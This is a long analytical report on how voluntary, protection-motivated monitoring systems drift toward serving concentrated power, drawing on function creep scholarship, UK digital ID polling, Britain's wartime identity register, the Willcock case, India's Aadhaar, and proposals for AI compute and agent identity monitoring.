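# When the public asks for monitoring infrastructure that later serves concentrated power

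## The pattern and how to recognise it

Monitoring infrastructure is a lasting system of registers, sensors, identifiers or checks that records who people are, where they are or what they do. Examples include population registers, street camera networks, police fingerprint databases and identity checks at banks. People often ask for such systems, or join them willingly, because they want protection from crime, fraud, illness or attack. Some of these systems have later given a government or company power over the same people who wanted protection. This change can take years and can happen without anyone planning it.

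In an invented example, the residents of a housing estate respond to a run of burglaries by asking for a gate with a camera that reads number plates. Households can choose whether to register their cars and regular visitors, a committee of neighbours keeps the log, and the burglaries stop. Over the next few years, an insurer starts offering discounts only to registered households, and couriers stop delivering to the others. The committee tires of the work and passes the log to a security firm. The estate's landlord then buys the firm, searches four years of arrivals and departures for signs of subletting, and declines to renew the leases of tenants whose visitors stayed too often. The gate still keeps burglars out, but no resident ever agreed to give the landlord that power.

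Concentrated power is the ability of one government, agency, company or small group to impose its will on many people with little check. The landlord has it on a small scale, because the tenants cannot inspect the log or vote the landlord out, and may have nowhere else to live. Records become dangerous when their holder can attach a consequence to them, such as a refusal or an arrest, and the people in the records have no ready way to fight it. A statistics office may know everyone's address and still have little power over anyone, so long as it cannot act on individual records and a court would stop it if it tried. It also matters that the system lasts. Unlike a detective's file from a week of following one suspect, a register keeps collecting after the original worry has faded, and whoever takes it over gets the past entries too.

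### Purpose limitation and function creep

Data protection law already has a rule against this kind of reuse, called purpose limitation. According to *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), the rule is as old as data protection law, and in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) it has two parts. Purpose specification requires the collector to name "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" at the outset, and compatible use forbids later processing that conflicts with them. The rule is meant to contain risk by limiting what anyone may lawfully do with the data. On the estate, such a rule would let the committee search the log after a break-in but bar the landlord from searching it for subtenants.

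The rule has wide exceptions, however. A new purpose is lawful if it is close enough to the old one, the person consents, or another legal ground applies, such as scientific research. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Kornweitz adds that it is often unclear what makes a purpose incompatible. He also notes that police and intelligence services with broad security mandates can override the limit and may then obtain data from other authorities, including immigration services.

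Scholars use the term "function creep" for a system's drift past its purpose. Writers on technology and surveillance had used it in hundreds of publications a year, but nobody had analysed it until the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops did in *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, meaning what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because it makes the system a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because it happens so gradually that nobody marks the point at which it occurs. It is contestable because people who noticed it would have grounds to object.

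Koops does not define function creep as growth, because systems acquire new uses all the time and people usually call that innovation. His introduction asks why gradual expansion should trouble anyone, and why authors describe it with a word that suggests stealth. If the gate on the estate is also set to open for ambulances, it has gained a function, and hardly any tenant will mind. On Koops's account, expansion becomes creep when it brings a qualitative change that the people responsible do not acknowledge as needing discussion. He draws on argumentation theory, the study of how people argue. Someone who cries "function creep" is claiming that an apparently straight line of small extensions contains a jump, and is calling for the debate that was avoided because each step was small. A system can therefore grow tenfold without creep, while giving a single new reader access to the log can be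 creep even if the system records no extra people.

The definition is hard to use as a test. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) argues that privacy law looks to social norms to decide what counts as a violation, while people get used to being observed. By ignoring small, frequent encroachments, such as those from cameras and sensors on doorbells, glasses and watches, the law helps to shift the norm. If this is right, people may not protest after ten years about a change they would have fought on the first day, and their silence would show very little. It is safer to compare what the system does now with what its promoters told people when they joined.

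### Is reuse the exception or the rule?

Kornweitz calls function creep the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems rather than a lapse, because the ability to add functions is one of the core features designers build into them. A system that controls entry to a company's grounds can also track attendance, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it could be used to check whether workers wore masks and kept their distance. In his view, treating each instance as an anomaly suggests that the designers had the system under control in the first place, and leaves aside the question of who gets to decide what the proper use was.

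His main case comes from humanitarian aid. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food agency, works with local partners who enter recipients' biometric data, such as fingerprints, into a database called SCOPE. When the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would punish them as suppliers of data to the United States. The agency said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The database was still being used as before, but the possibility of another use had already put people at risk.

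This objection is partly right, but Koops's definition does not require creep to be rare, so the finding that reuse is ordinary does not refute it. The main disagreement is over remedies. Koops recommends regularly reviewing what a system does and publicly justifying each change. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, whom Kornweitz discusses, would build the limit into the software, so that a police prediction system pauses when a use looks incompatible and waits for a person to clear it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can itself hurt people, such as those who cannot get documents from an office until the system runs, and that faith in control by design is what lets creep happen.

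His claim that creep is the normal mode of *any* algorithmic system goes further than his evidence, which is a set of illustrative cases without a count. A system can be designed for easy reuse without anyone ever turning it against the people it records. The Syrian case shows a serious and well-founded fear, but does not show that anyone used the food database to control the people in it.

### Four conditions for a full case

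Because new uses are so common, they cannot be what marks out the pattern. A full case meets four conditions:

1. People asked for the system or joined it freely.
2. Its stated aim was protection.
3. It later gave a state or a company control over them.
4. The system itself made that control easier.

Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database of asylum seekers and people who cross its borders illegally, does not fit the pattern because nobody joins it by choice. Member states must take the fingerprints of every asylum applicant aged fourteen or over. *The EURODAC debate*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the dispute over new uses of this data as one about function creep and about authorities who break the promises they made when they collected it. In 2013 the EU changed the rules to give national police forces and Europol, its police agency, access to the database.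 Eurodac is therefore useful evidence of how police gain access to a register, but not of why people ask for one.

The relevant aim is the one the promoters announced, because people relied on it when they joined. Whether they were sincere is a separate question, which may be impossible to answer from the records. A shop's loyalty card falls outside the pattern even if the shop later misuses the data, because shoppers sign up for discounts.

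A case fits the pattern only if concentrated power actually controls the monitoring infrastructure. During the pandemic, critics of contact-tracing apps warned of "mission creep", in which governments might use the technology for policing or companies might use the data for commercial ends. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps*, a paper written for Scotland's Covid-19 response, covers these warnings well, including worries about the private firms that handled National Health Service data. An app that people feared but nobody misused does not fit the pattern, though the fear may have helped to prevent a case that would.

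The requirement that the system made control easier is the hardest to judge, because it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. A government with a large police force can persecute people without a register, so the useful questions are what it would have had to do instead, how long that would have taken, and whether anyone could have obstructed it. Digital records often change the answers. *A Failure to "Do No Harm"*, a study of India's biometric identity programme Aadhaar, describes the decline of "privacy by obscurity", the accidental protection that clumsy paper files once gave. A drawer of inked fingerprint cards can be searched only slowly and only in the office that holds it, while an official at one terminal can search millions of digital fingerprints in moments.

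Many famous examples of surveillance meet only some of these conditions. In several, the state forced people to enrol, and in others the control would probably have come anyway. This report uses such cases only to show how one step of the process works.

### The steps of the process

The process has five steps, and the story of the estate contains all of them:

1. Demand. People face a threat, or believe they do, and ask for a system that promises to deal with it. The residents want a gate.
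2. Loss of choice. Other people and institutions come to rely on the system until staying out costs too much. The unregistered household can refuse in principle, but it pays more for insurance and gets no parcels.
3. New uses. Someone finds that the records answer questions nobody had in mind at the start. A log of cars is also a log of who sleeps where.
4. Change of hands. The records pass to a new holder, through a sale, a contract, a legal order or a change of government. The landlord acquires the log by acquiring the firm.
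5. Exclusion. The holder uses the system to refuse people something they need, in this instance a home.

Real cases can skip a step or take the steps in another order. On the estate, the landlord searched for subtenants after the log had changed hands. Loss of choice also does harm at the later steps, because consent is one of the exceptions to purpose limitation. When a household cannot receive parcels without registering, its agreement to new terms is weak evidence of what it wants.

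Function creep happens mainly at the step where new uses appear, but control can also grow in other ways. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi distinguishes it from altered affordances, where new technical abilities make an existing legal power more intrusive, and from safeguard rollbacks, where lawmakers weaken the limits on a system whose stated purpose stays the same.

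### Three current proposals

Governments, companies and researchers are now proposing or building three kinds of monitoring infrastructure for AI, each in the name of safety or security. All three are too new to count as full cases. They record chips, accounts and programs, and through those, people and firms.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute monitoring means tracking where those chips are, who uses them, and how much or what kind of work they do. One form is location verification. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses it as a way for American regulators to catch chip smugglers.

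Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customers are, and often to report or refuse some of them. Banks have long worked under such rules, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes a version for cloud providers, under which they would check who is renting large amounts of compute, who ultimately owns the customer and what the work is for. An American export rule in force since 19 November 2026 already pushes data centres in that direction. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

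An agent identity scheme gives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) an identifier or credential, often linked to the person or firm responsible for it. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system that divides the information linking an agent to its owner between two government agencies. They concede that a state able to compel both agencies can identify the owner.

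## Why people ask for monitoring

The residents of the estate had good reason to want their gate. Burglars had broken into their houses, the residents expected the gate to stop them within weeks, and each household felt the benefit as soon as it registered its car. The harm was years away, might never have come, and would fall mostly on other people. Much of the demand for monitoring comes from similar tradeoffs, which can lead careful people to build something that leaves them all worse off.

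### A scheme that everyone joins and nobody should want

Suppose a country of one million people opens a voluntary identity scheme. Each person who enrols gains 10 units of benefit, in money or saved time. Each enrolment also makes the dataset slightly more useful for coercion, which harms every person in the country by 0.00002 units, whether or not they have enrolled. One enrolment therefore does 20 units of harm in total.

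A person who enrols gains 10 and loses 0.00002 from her own enrolment. This is true however many others have joined, so she is always better off enrolling. But once all million people have enrolled, each has gained 10 and lost 1,000,000 × 0.00002 = 20, which leaves everyone 10 worse off than if the scheme had never opened. Economists call a loss that one person's choice imposes on others a negative externality.

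The damage is hard to see while it builds up. After *k* enrolments, a member's balance is 10 − 0.00002*k*, which stays positive until 500,000 people have joined. Until then, only people outside the scheme are losing, so members have little reason to listen to a critic.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The total damage from one enrolment has to exceed the private gain. If each enrolment took only 0.000005 from each person, its damage would total 5, and universal enrolment would leave everyone 5 better off. The damage must also be spread across everybody, because a person who bore the full 20 from her own enrolment would not enrol. And people have to decide individually. In a referendum on whether to have the scheme, the same million people would vote it down, although every one of them would enrol if it passed.

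The example also treats the harm as certain, but in practice it is only a risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile government inherits the full register and does 2,000 of harm to each person. The expected harm is still 20 per person, but in 99 out of 100 such countries everyone ends up 10 better off and remembers a scheme that worked. Good experience with a register is therefore weak evidence that it was worth the risk.

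A shared safety benefit can reverse the result. Suppose each enrolment also gives every person a benefit *s*, because the scheme catches more fraud as it grows. If everyone enrols, each person ends up with 10 + 1,000,000*s* − 20, which is zero at *s* = 0.00001 and 20 at *s* = 0.00003. At the higher value, universal enrolment is the best outcome. If the private gain then disappears and enrolling takes effort valued at 1, each person would still be 9 better off if everyone joined (30 − 20 − 1), but nobody has a reason to. Contact-tracing apps are close to this case, since a user who isolates after a warning mostly protects other people. Individual choice can therefore produce too little monitoring as well as too much, and the number of sign-ups is a poor measure of whether a scheme is worth having.

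### Fear, trust and promises of privacy

People become more willing to accept surveillance when they feel threatened. Between November 2001 and January 2002, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans about trading civil liberties for security, and reported the results in *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. People who distrusted the federal government were less willing to make the trade, whatever their level of fear. Davis and Silver measured fear but did not assign it at random, so some other trait of fearful people could explain part of the link.

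People gave similar answers during the pandemic. Altmann and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, described a hypothetical app to 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. About three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install it. The main obstacles were worries about security and privacy, and lack of trust in the government. However, agreeing to install a hypothetical app takes little effort, so the figure is best read as a measure of goodwill in the first months of the emergency.

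In experiments, better privacy protection plays only a modest role in enrolment, though it ought to raise enrolment if distrust is the obstacle. In *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?*, Li, Cobb and colleagues (2021) showed 1,963 Americans versions of an app that differed in whether data sat on a central server, whether the app used location, who provided it and how it presented security risks. These differences mattered less than the respondents' own traits, such as how much they cared about helping others and how risky they thought Covid-19 was.

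Reassurance can work even when it is irrelevant. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, reports a field experiment with 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up private data for a small reward; the researchers offered some of them pizza for their friends' email addresses. Irrelevant but comforting information about privacy protection made students less likely to avoid surveillance, regardless of their stated preferences. The pizza offer is similar to the enrolment example because the student gets the reward while the friends lose privacy.

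### Britain's digital ID plan

Britain abolished its wartime identity card in 1952, but approval of the idea was high for decades. In a 1995 telephone poll, reproduced in Ipsos' *ID Cards* (2026), 75% supported a national card and 17% opposed it. In July 2025 Ipsos asked 1,116 adults online, and 57% were in favour (*57% of Britons support national ID card scheme*). The change from telephone to online polling makes the long-term trend unreliable. The most popular reasons for support in 2025 were practical, such as having a single card for ID, passport and driving licence (43%), followed closely by preventing illegal immigration (40%).

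Some people already had doubts in July. At the end of that month's survey, after questions about the pros and cons, Ipsos asked about a *digital* card, and support fell to 38%, with 32% opposed. Support may have fallen both because of the word "digital" and because respondents had spent several minutes thinking about the subject.

In late September 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID to curb illegal migration. At first it was to be compulsory for employers' right-to-work checks. The research group More in Common found 53% support for digital ID in June and 31% within days of the announcement, according to Nation.Cymru's *Support for digital ID plummets after Starmer announces policy* (2025). YouGov (2025) polled 4,920 adults on 26 September and found them almost evenly split.

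| Poll | Question about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| More in Common, June 2025 (Nation.Cymru) | National digital ID card | 53% | 19% |
| Ipsos, July 2025 | National ID card | 57% | 19% |
| Ipsos, July 2025 | Digital ID card | 38% | 32% |
| YouGov, 26 September 2025 | Digital ID card system | 42% | 45% |
| More in Common, after the announcement (Nation.Cymru) | National digital ID card | 31% | 45% |
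| Ipsos, January 2026 | National ID card | 32% | 40% |
| Ipsos, January 2026 | Digital ID card | 25% | 46% |

Opposition rose in every group that Ipsos broke out in January. It rose most among voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration, going up 35 points to 63% even though the government had presented the scheme as a tool against illegal migration. Among opponents across all parties, 60% said people already had enough identification, 52% did not trust the government and 48% feared the start of a police state. Making a digital card optional reduced opposition only from 48% to 40%.

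The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, disputes that support collapsed. Its report *What Does the UK Public Think About Digital ID?* (2026) covers 2,028 people whom the research firm Yonder interviewed in March 2024 and again in January 2026. Of these, 43% supported a digital ID system and 37% opposed it. Interviewing the same people twice is a good way to see who changed their minds, and 35% had become less favourable while 25% had become more so. But about half of the original 4,008 did not take part the second time, and the institute has long campaigned for digital ID. Its poll and Ipsos's both show a fall, but the institute describes the drop in net support (support minus opposition) as slight, while Ipsos found that support alone had dropped 25 points since July.

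These before-and-after polls cannot isolate what changed people's views, because the announcement introduced a compulsory element, a purpose, an unpopular sponsor and a noisy opposition campaign all at once. One explanation from the Tony Blair Institute, which bears on the enrolment example, is that people struggled to name the benefits of digital ID without prompting, while its risks felt "personal, tangible and immediate". This is the reverse of the usual case, in which the benefits are vivid and the risks remote.

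A petition against the plan drew 2.98 million signatures, according to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), and in January 2026 the government gave up on compulsory digital ID but kept the compulsory checks. Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) quotes Starmer telling Parliament, "There will be checks, they will be digital and they will be mandatory." The government consulted on a voluntary scheme in the spring. In July Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, dropped the national ID altogether.

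Britain has given up a government-issued digital identity but kept much of the system around it, including many of the occasions on which people must prove who they are. According to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026), the new government kept its single login for public services, its app and its digital wallet, and expected to issue a digital driving licence shortly. When asked what it had cancelled, the prime minister's spokesperson pointed to the consultation and departments' preparatory work. New Vision reports in *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) that employers must still check every worker's right to work. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, counts 275 private firms that provide identity services such as these checks (*Managing digital identity*, 2026).

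### Who does the asking

Approving a scheme that a pollster describes shows less demand than asking for one. Ipsos opens its question by telling people that there has been talk of the government introducing a card, so even the 75% who approved in 1995 were responding to someone else's idea. Demand is closer to spontaneous when a threatened group organises and pays for a system itself, as American homeowners' associations do when they buy number-plate cameras, though the companies that sell the cameras also market to them.

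The Institute for Government traces the pressure for Britain's ID plan to Tony Blair, Labour backbenchers and the think tank Labour Together, which proposed a mandatory "Britcard". *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, by the institute's Dunlop and Rutter, describes a policy that officials developed in secret for a prime minister's office anxious to look tough on irregular migration. The policy had not been in Labour's manifesto. Private identity firms had reason to be wary, since a state product might replace theirs, and the National Audit Office notes that some government announcements had worried them about their future role.

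Officials also shaped what people thought the digital ID scheme was for. When Yonder asked people to name benefits unprompted, they most often mentioned immigration control and illegal working, which the Tony Blair Institute attributes to how the government had framed its announcement. In Yonder's statistical model, opinions instead tracked beliefs about value for money and everyday usefulness, and whether people saw digital ID as inevitable. Support based on inevitability is an odd kind of demand, because people who accept a system that seems unavoidable have resigned themselves to it, and a government can produce that feeling just by announcing the system.

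The institute then tested arguments for digital ID. Yonder gave each group of respondents one of four favourable descriptions and compared their answers with a control group's. Net support rose to between 16 and 25 points depending on the description, and between one in ten and one in six of the initial opponents changed sides. These gains measure the effect of hearing only one side. One description offered Aadhaar, India's biometric programme, as an example of secure identity but did not mention the security and privacy problems that the National Audit Office says it had early on. Respondents who had also read about those problems might have moved less.

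Promoters also choose how much of the plan to present first. Statewatch's *Joint briefing on the “do not introduce digital ID cards” parliamentary petition*, a document by campaigners against the scheme, quotes a proponent who said right-to-work checks would come first because doing everything at once would make the public "really sceptical". To its credit, the government's guidance did list later uses, including rent checks, benefits, banking and voting, but the order of introduction meant that the public would first encounter the scheme in its narrowest form.

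### Rules for AI companies and checks on AI users

Most Americans favour oversight of AI. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, a study with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. Of those surveyed, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted the government to keep such rules even if they slowed AI development. Opinion may have changed since, but support on both questions could fall considerably and still be a majority.

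Those answers concern duties on developers, which most respondents will never have to carry out. A rule tying AI use to a verified identity would apply to the respondents themselves, so support for developer duties is poor evidence of support for such a rule. Britain's experience is a closer guide to how people might react to identity checks on AI accounts. Approval of the general idea was broad there, but much of it disappeared when people learned who would run the scheme and what they would have to do.

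### Whether people are judging correctly

People who welcome monitoring may be right. Burglary, fraud and epidemics harm people now, and most people can reasonably expect never to live under a hostile government like the one in the example. They also seem to distinguish between schemes. Davis and Silver's respondents were less willing to give up civil liberties when they distrusted the government, and Britons who had supported an identity card in principle turned against a particular one within weeks, even though the government presented it as a way to control migration. If the public were merely frightened or gullible, that card should have kept more support.

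However, people need to know the terms of a monitoring system to judge it well. Britons could read in the government's own guidance how the scheme might develop. Early users of TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing app, were told that their data would be used only for contact tracing, but later learned that the police could obtain it. People also cannot weigh uses that a system's future owner has not yet thought of.

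Even perfect information would not solve the problem in the enrolment example, because everyone in it already judges her own position correctly. The problem is that each person decides only about her own record, whereas a voter can weigh what a scheme would do to the whole country. This may be why many people in Britain already hold some form of digital identity, often by choice and for convenience, as the National Audit Office notes, even though more people told Ipsos they opposed a national scheme than supported one.

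## How a voluntary scheme becomes hard to refuse

Everyone in the enrolment example joined because they gained something. In real populations, some people dislike being on a register more than they value its benefits, and they will stay out as long as that is easy. A government that wants them on the register can make refusing harder without making enrolment compulsory, by tying the scheme to things they need, such as food, a pension or a phone line.

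### An example with seven services

Suppose people's reluctance to join an identity scheme is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a person with a reluctance of 4 will put up with up to 4 units of trouble to stay out. Each service that starts to require the scheme adds 1.5 units of trouble for people who refuse, through queues, paperwork or lost benefits. When four services require it, refusing means 6 units of trouble, so the 60% of people whose reluctance is below 6 enrol. When seven require it, refusing means 10.5 units and everyone enrols.

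| Services that require the scheme | Cost of refusing | Share enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 6 | 9 | 90% |
| 7 | 10.5 | 100% |

High enrolment also leads more services to require the scheme. A bank that accepts other documents has to train staff to check them, which is worth doing while many customers haven't enrolled. Once most customers have enrolled, the bank can stop accepting other documents and lose little business.

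Suppose the government makes the scheme a requirement for two services, which enrols 30% of people, and five private providers will do the same once enrolment passes 25%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% respectively. The first provider follows at once. That lifts enrolment to 45%, which brings in the second, and so on until all seven services require the scheme and everyone has joined, although nobody decided that it should be compulsory. If the government had started with only one service, enrolment would have stopped at 15%.

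The final figure of 100% would be the same if everyone had wanted to join. But the average member has a reluctance of 5 and, unless the services have improved by more than that, would rather the scheme had never started.

The example assumes that everyone uses all seven services. In practice a person living on state benefits may depend on five of them and a wealthy person on one, so the pressure falls mostly on the poor. It also assumes that refusers have no good substitute. If the law made every provider accept another document instead, and using it added a burden of only 0.2 per service, a refuser would bear a total of 1.4 across the seven services and just 14% of people would enrol.

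### Britain's forgotten register and its successor

British officials learned the value of such links after an identity card scheme failed. In 1915 the Cabinet was debating conscription for the First World War, and ministers wanted to know how many men were still available. As the historian Jon Agar describes in *Identity cards in Britain*, officials registered the whole adult population, issued identity cards and soon counted 1,413,900 available men in England and Wales. Ministers then lost interest. People mislaid their cards or left them in drawers, and when the register closed in 1919 the *Manchester Guardian* likened the news to "reading the funeral service over a mummy".

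Sylvanus Vivian, who became Registrar-General in 1921, had watched this happen and later had to design a replacement. Drawing on government files, Christine Bellamy's *The Paradox of National Registration in a Liberal State* (2019) traces his ideas to an early job in national health insurance. He had concluded there that the law could not make everyone comply, because "it is impossible to prosecute a whole population". A government could instead put the duty on a few people it could prosecute, such as employers, or tie registration to something people would do anyway in their own interest. Britain's 2025 digital ID plan put the duty on employers, through right-to-work checks.

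In 1934 Vivian wrote that a register with too little value of its own "must derive a parasitic vitality from established national institutions", meaning that it had to be attached to something people needed in order to survive. He chose food. He expected the public to distrust any register that helped the army find conscripts, but a man who hoped to avoid the army would still want his rations, and if one system served both purposes, he could not easily get them without registering.

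Parliament passed the National Registration Act in September 1939, and at the end of that month officials began a register of about forty million people. Agar lists its declared purposes as national service, national security and rationing. People had to show their identity card at a local office to renew a ration book, so anyone without a card soon lost the legal right to rationed food.

This card was compulsory from the start. Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK* notes that a uniformed police officer could demand it, and that failing to comply with the Act could bring a £5 fine or a month in prison. The wartime register therefore shows how links to services work, but not how people come to adopt a scheme freely. The comparison with 1915 is still useful because that register was also compulsory, and people ignored it. Other things had changed by 1939, including a central index that let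 officials follow people who moved, so the ration book does not fully explain the difference.

### From three purposes to thirty-nine agencies

Agar found that thirty-nine government agencies were using the records eleven years after the Act. According to Bellamy, by 1949 people needed the card to get a passport, use a labour exchange, join a council housing list, claim for war damage or withdraw money from the Post Office Savings Bank.

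In August 1951 the Conservative MP Leonard Gammans asked the health minister, Hilary Marquand, what identity cards were still for. According to Hansard (1951), the record of parliamentary debates, Marquand named passports, savings bank withdrawals, food rationing, family allowances, medical treatment and tax credits left over from the war. Gammans pointed out that only food rationing was new since the 1930s, and asked how people had managed before. Marquand answered that the register made these things easier. When another MP asked whether the National Health Service (NHS) could run without the cards, he said it was not impossible, but numbers were "enormously more convenient". He was probably right about the convenience, but a rule that saves clerks time can also deny a passport or a place on a housing list to someone who refuses to comply, and his answer didn't address that.

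The figure of thirty-nine agencies does not show how much each one learned. Bellamy thinks historians have exaggerated the register's reach. No outside agency could search it directly, and officials normally refused to give addresses to debt collectors or tax authorities. Apart from routine work on national insurance and conscription, they supplied only about 100,000 addresses to other departments and agencies, including the police, in the register's lifetime. Officials had a practical reason for restraint, since the register relied on people to report their own changes of address. Vivian's successor, George North, warned that people would stop telling the truth once they knew the information might be used against them.

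In Agar's less comforting account, officials often granted requests on minor matters, and no data protection law prevented them. Both accounts can be true. Head office had a strict policy, but Bellamy herself says nobody can know how closely local offices followed it.

### Was the register worth its cost?

Around 1950 civil servants tried to work out what the register was worth. It cost £800,000 a year to run. Without it, other offices would have had to spend £222,000 a year replacing what they could of its services. The civil servants valued the services that only the register could provide, mainly finding people such as criminals, reservists and escaped mental patients, at between £300,000 and £500,000. That made the total value between £522,000 and £722,000, so the register lost money even by the estimate of officials whom Agar judged friendly to it. Their one remaining strong argument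 was that setting up a new register would cost an extra million pounds if another war came.

One of the officials also considered what would happen "if this country went communist or fascist", and concluded that the register would be very handy for finding any individual the authorities disliked, but poor at identifying groups. It could pick out foreigners, people of a given age and sex, and people in a given occupation, but not Jews, Catholic priests or members of a political party. This "totalitarian" argument, as the official called it, treats the limited information in the register as the main safeguard. That is reasonable, but a new government could have added questions to the forms, and people who depended on the card for their food would have found it hard to leave them blank.

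### Willcock v Muckle

In 1941 the government allowed police to demand the card even for minor traffic offences, and by 1950 many officers did so routinely. That December Constable Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding in north London and asked for his card. Willcock had twice stood for Parliament as a Liberal. According to Egan's *Harry Willcock*, he refused, saying "I am a Liberal, and I am against this sort of thing". In court he argued that the emergency behind the 1939 Act was over. The magistrates convicted him but gave him an absolute discharge, which carries no penalty, and he appealed.

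In June 1951 seven judges heard *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* and ruled against Willcock, because the government had never issued the formal order that would have ended the Act. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, emphatically approved of the discharge. He said that Parliament had passed the Act for security purposes, that demanding the card from "all and sundry" was "wholly unreasonable", and that using wartime laws in this way "tends to turn law-abiding citizens into law-breakers". The day after the judgment the government withdrew the 1941 order, and London's police soon demanded cards only in cases of serious crime or desertion.

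A Conservative government took office that October and abolished the card on 21 February 1952. Hansard (1952) records an expected saving of £500,000 and 1,500 staff. Another Hansard entry (1952), from October 1952, puts the saving at about £1 million, less £150,000 for a separate NHS register. The net saving is close to the £800,000 a year that the civil servants had calculated.

Historians disagree about how much Willcock contributed to the abolition of identity cards. Agar gives weight to Goddard's criticism and the gradual easing of rationing. Egan notes that Willcock's campaign soon ran out of momentum and that the Liberals did not mention identity cards in their 1951 manifesto. Bellamy's later article, *Why no population register in peacetime?*, gives more weight to money and disputes between departments than to fear of surveillance, which fits the way ministers presented the decision,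 as a saving. The judgment seems to have stopped the routine police checks, but the card lasted another eight months, until a government looking to cut spending abolished it.

Food rationing continued until 1954, so the ration offices evidently could feed people without the card, although the register had depended on rationing. Agar suspects that the NHS could have replaced rationing as the reason to keep the card. The NHS did keep using the old registration numbers, and the minister who announced the abolition warned that patients who could not give theirs might have difficulty getting treatment.

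### Aadhaar, India's voluntary number

Aadhaar is closer to the full pattern than the British card, because the first people to enrol were free to refuse. It is a twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans, name, date of birth, sex and address. UIDAI was set up in 2009 under Nandan Nilekani, a former head of the software company Infosys. The government wanted to give proof of identity to the many Indians who had no document that officials outside their village would accept, and to stop welfare fraud.

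When Naqvi and Bisht (2011) asked Nilekani about people who would be left out if service providers insisted on the Aadhaar number, he agreed that providers might make it mandatory. He said he would not call the number compulsory, but that it would "become ubiquitous". The planning minister described the same arrangement to Parliament in a written answer, the Lok Sabha's *Issuing of Aadhaar Card* (2012). Enrolment was voluntary, and each department would decide whether to require the number for its own schemes. Banks, phone companies and gas suppliers could already accept it as proof of identity, and the government had advised ministries to build on it.

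Under this arrangement, no single official was accountable for the total effect. The authority could truthfully say it forced nobody to enrol, and each department could say it had added only one requirement. Marquand had similarly replied to British MPs, in Hansard's *Identity cards*, that he was responsible for the register but not for how those entitled to demand the card used their powers.

Forbes India (2013) reported that a growing number of states and agencies required Aadhaar to buy cooking gas, register a marriage, rent a house or use other services, which sent more people to the enrolment centres. By then nearly 500 million had joined. Nilekani described a "virtuous cycle" in which more users attract more services and vice versa, and said the hard part was getting the first few hundred million users. He had also deliberately moved fast so that opponents had no time to organise. In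 December 2011 a parliamentary committee had rejected the bill that would have given the scheme a legal basis, but enrolment continued under an executive order.

In September 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that no agency could make Aadhaar a condition of providing services. Nilekani told Forbes India that the scheme was by now "irreversible". The Aadhaar Act of 2016 allowed the state to require the number for benefits paid from central funds. According to Governance Now's *Aadhaar as the foundation for cashless economy*, people without a number had to apply for one but could receive the benefit by other means until it arrived. In 2017 the government made Aadhaar mandatory for income tax returns, which Ghoshal (2017) asked Nilekani about in *Aadhaar is being demonised because it's so transparent*. The government also pressed for compulsory links to bank accounts and mobile phones.

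In its final judgment, in September 2018, the Supreme Court upheld the Act by four votes to one, including the requirements for welfare and income tax. It struck down compulsory links to bank accounts and phone numbers and stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar numbers. More than a billion people had enrolled by then, and those who had joined to keep a phone line stayed on the register even though the link was no longer compulsory. The following year Parliament changed the law so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar with the customer's consent.

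### Fraud, access and exclusion

Supporters say Aadhaar solved two problems that had long hurt the poor. Nilekani said many Indians had no identity the state recognised, and that a number valid in every state would let migrants open bank accounts and claim benefits. A Visa executive told Forbes India that only about 75% of attempts to open a bank or investment account succeeded, often after a month's wait, and that an Aadhaar check could make the process instant. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Brochure* (2023) argues that comparing fingerprints and irises makes it almost impossible for duplicate and invented claimants to get back onto welfare rolls.

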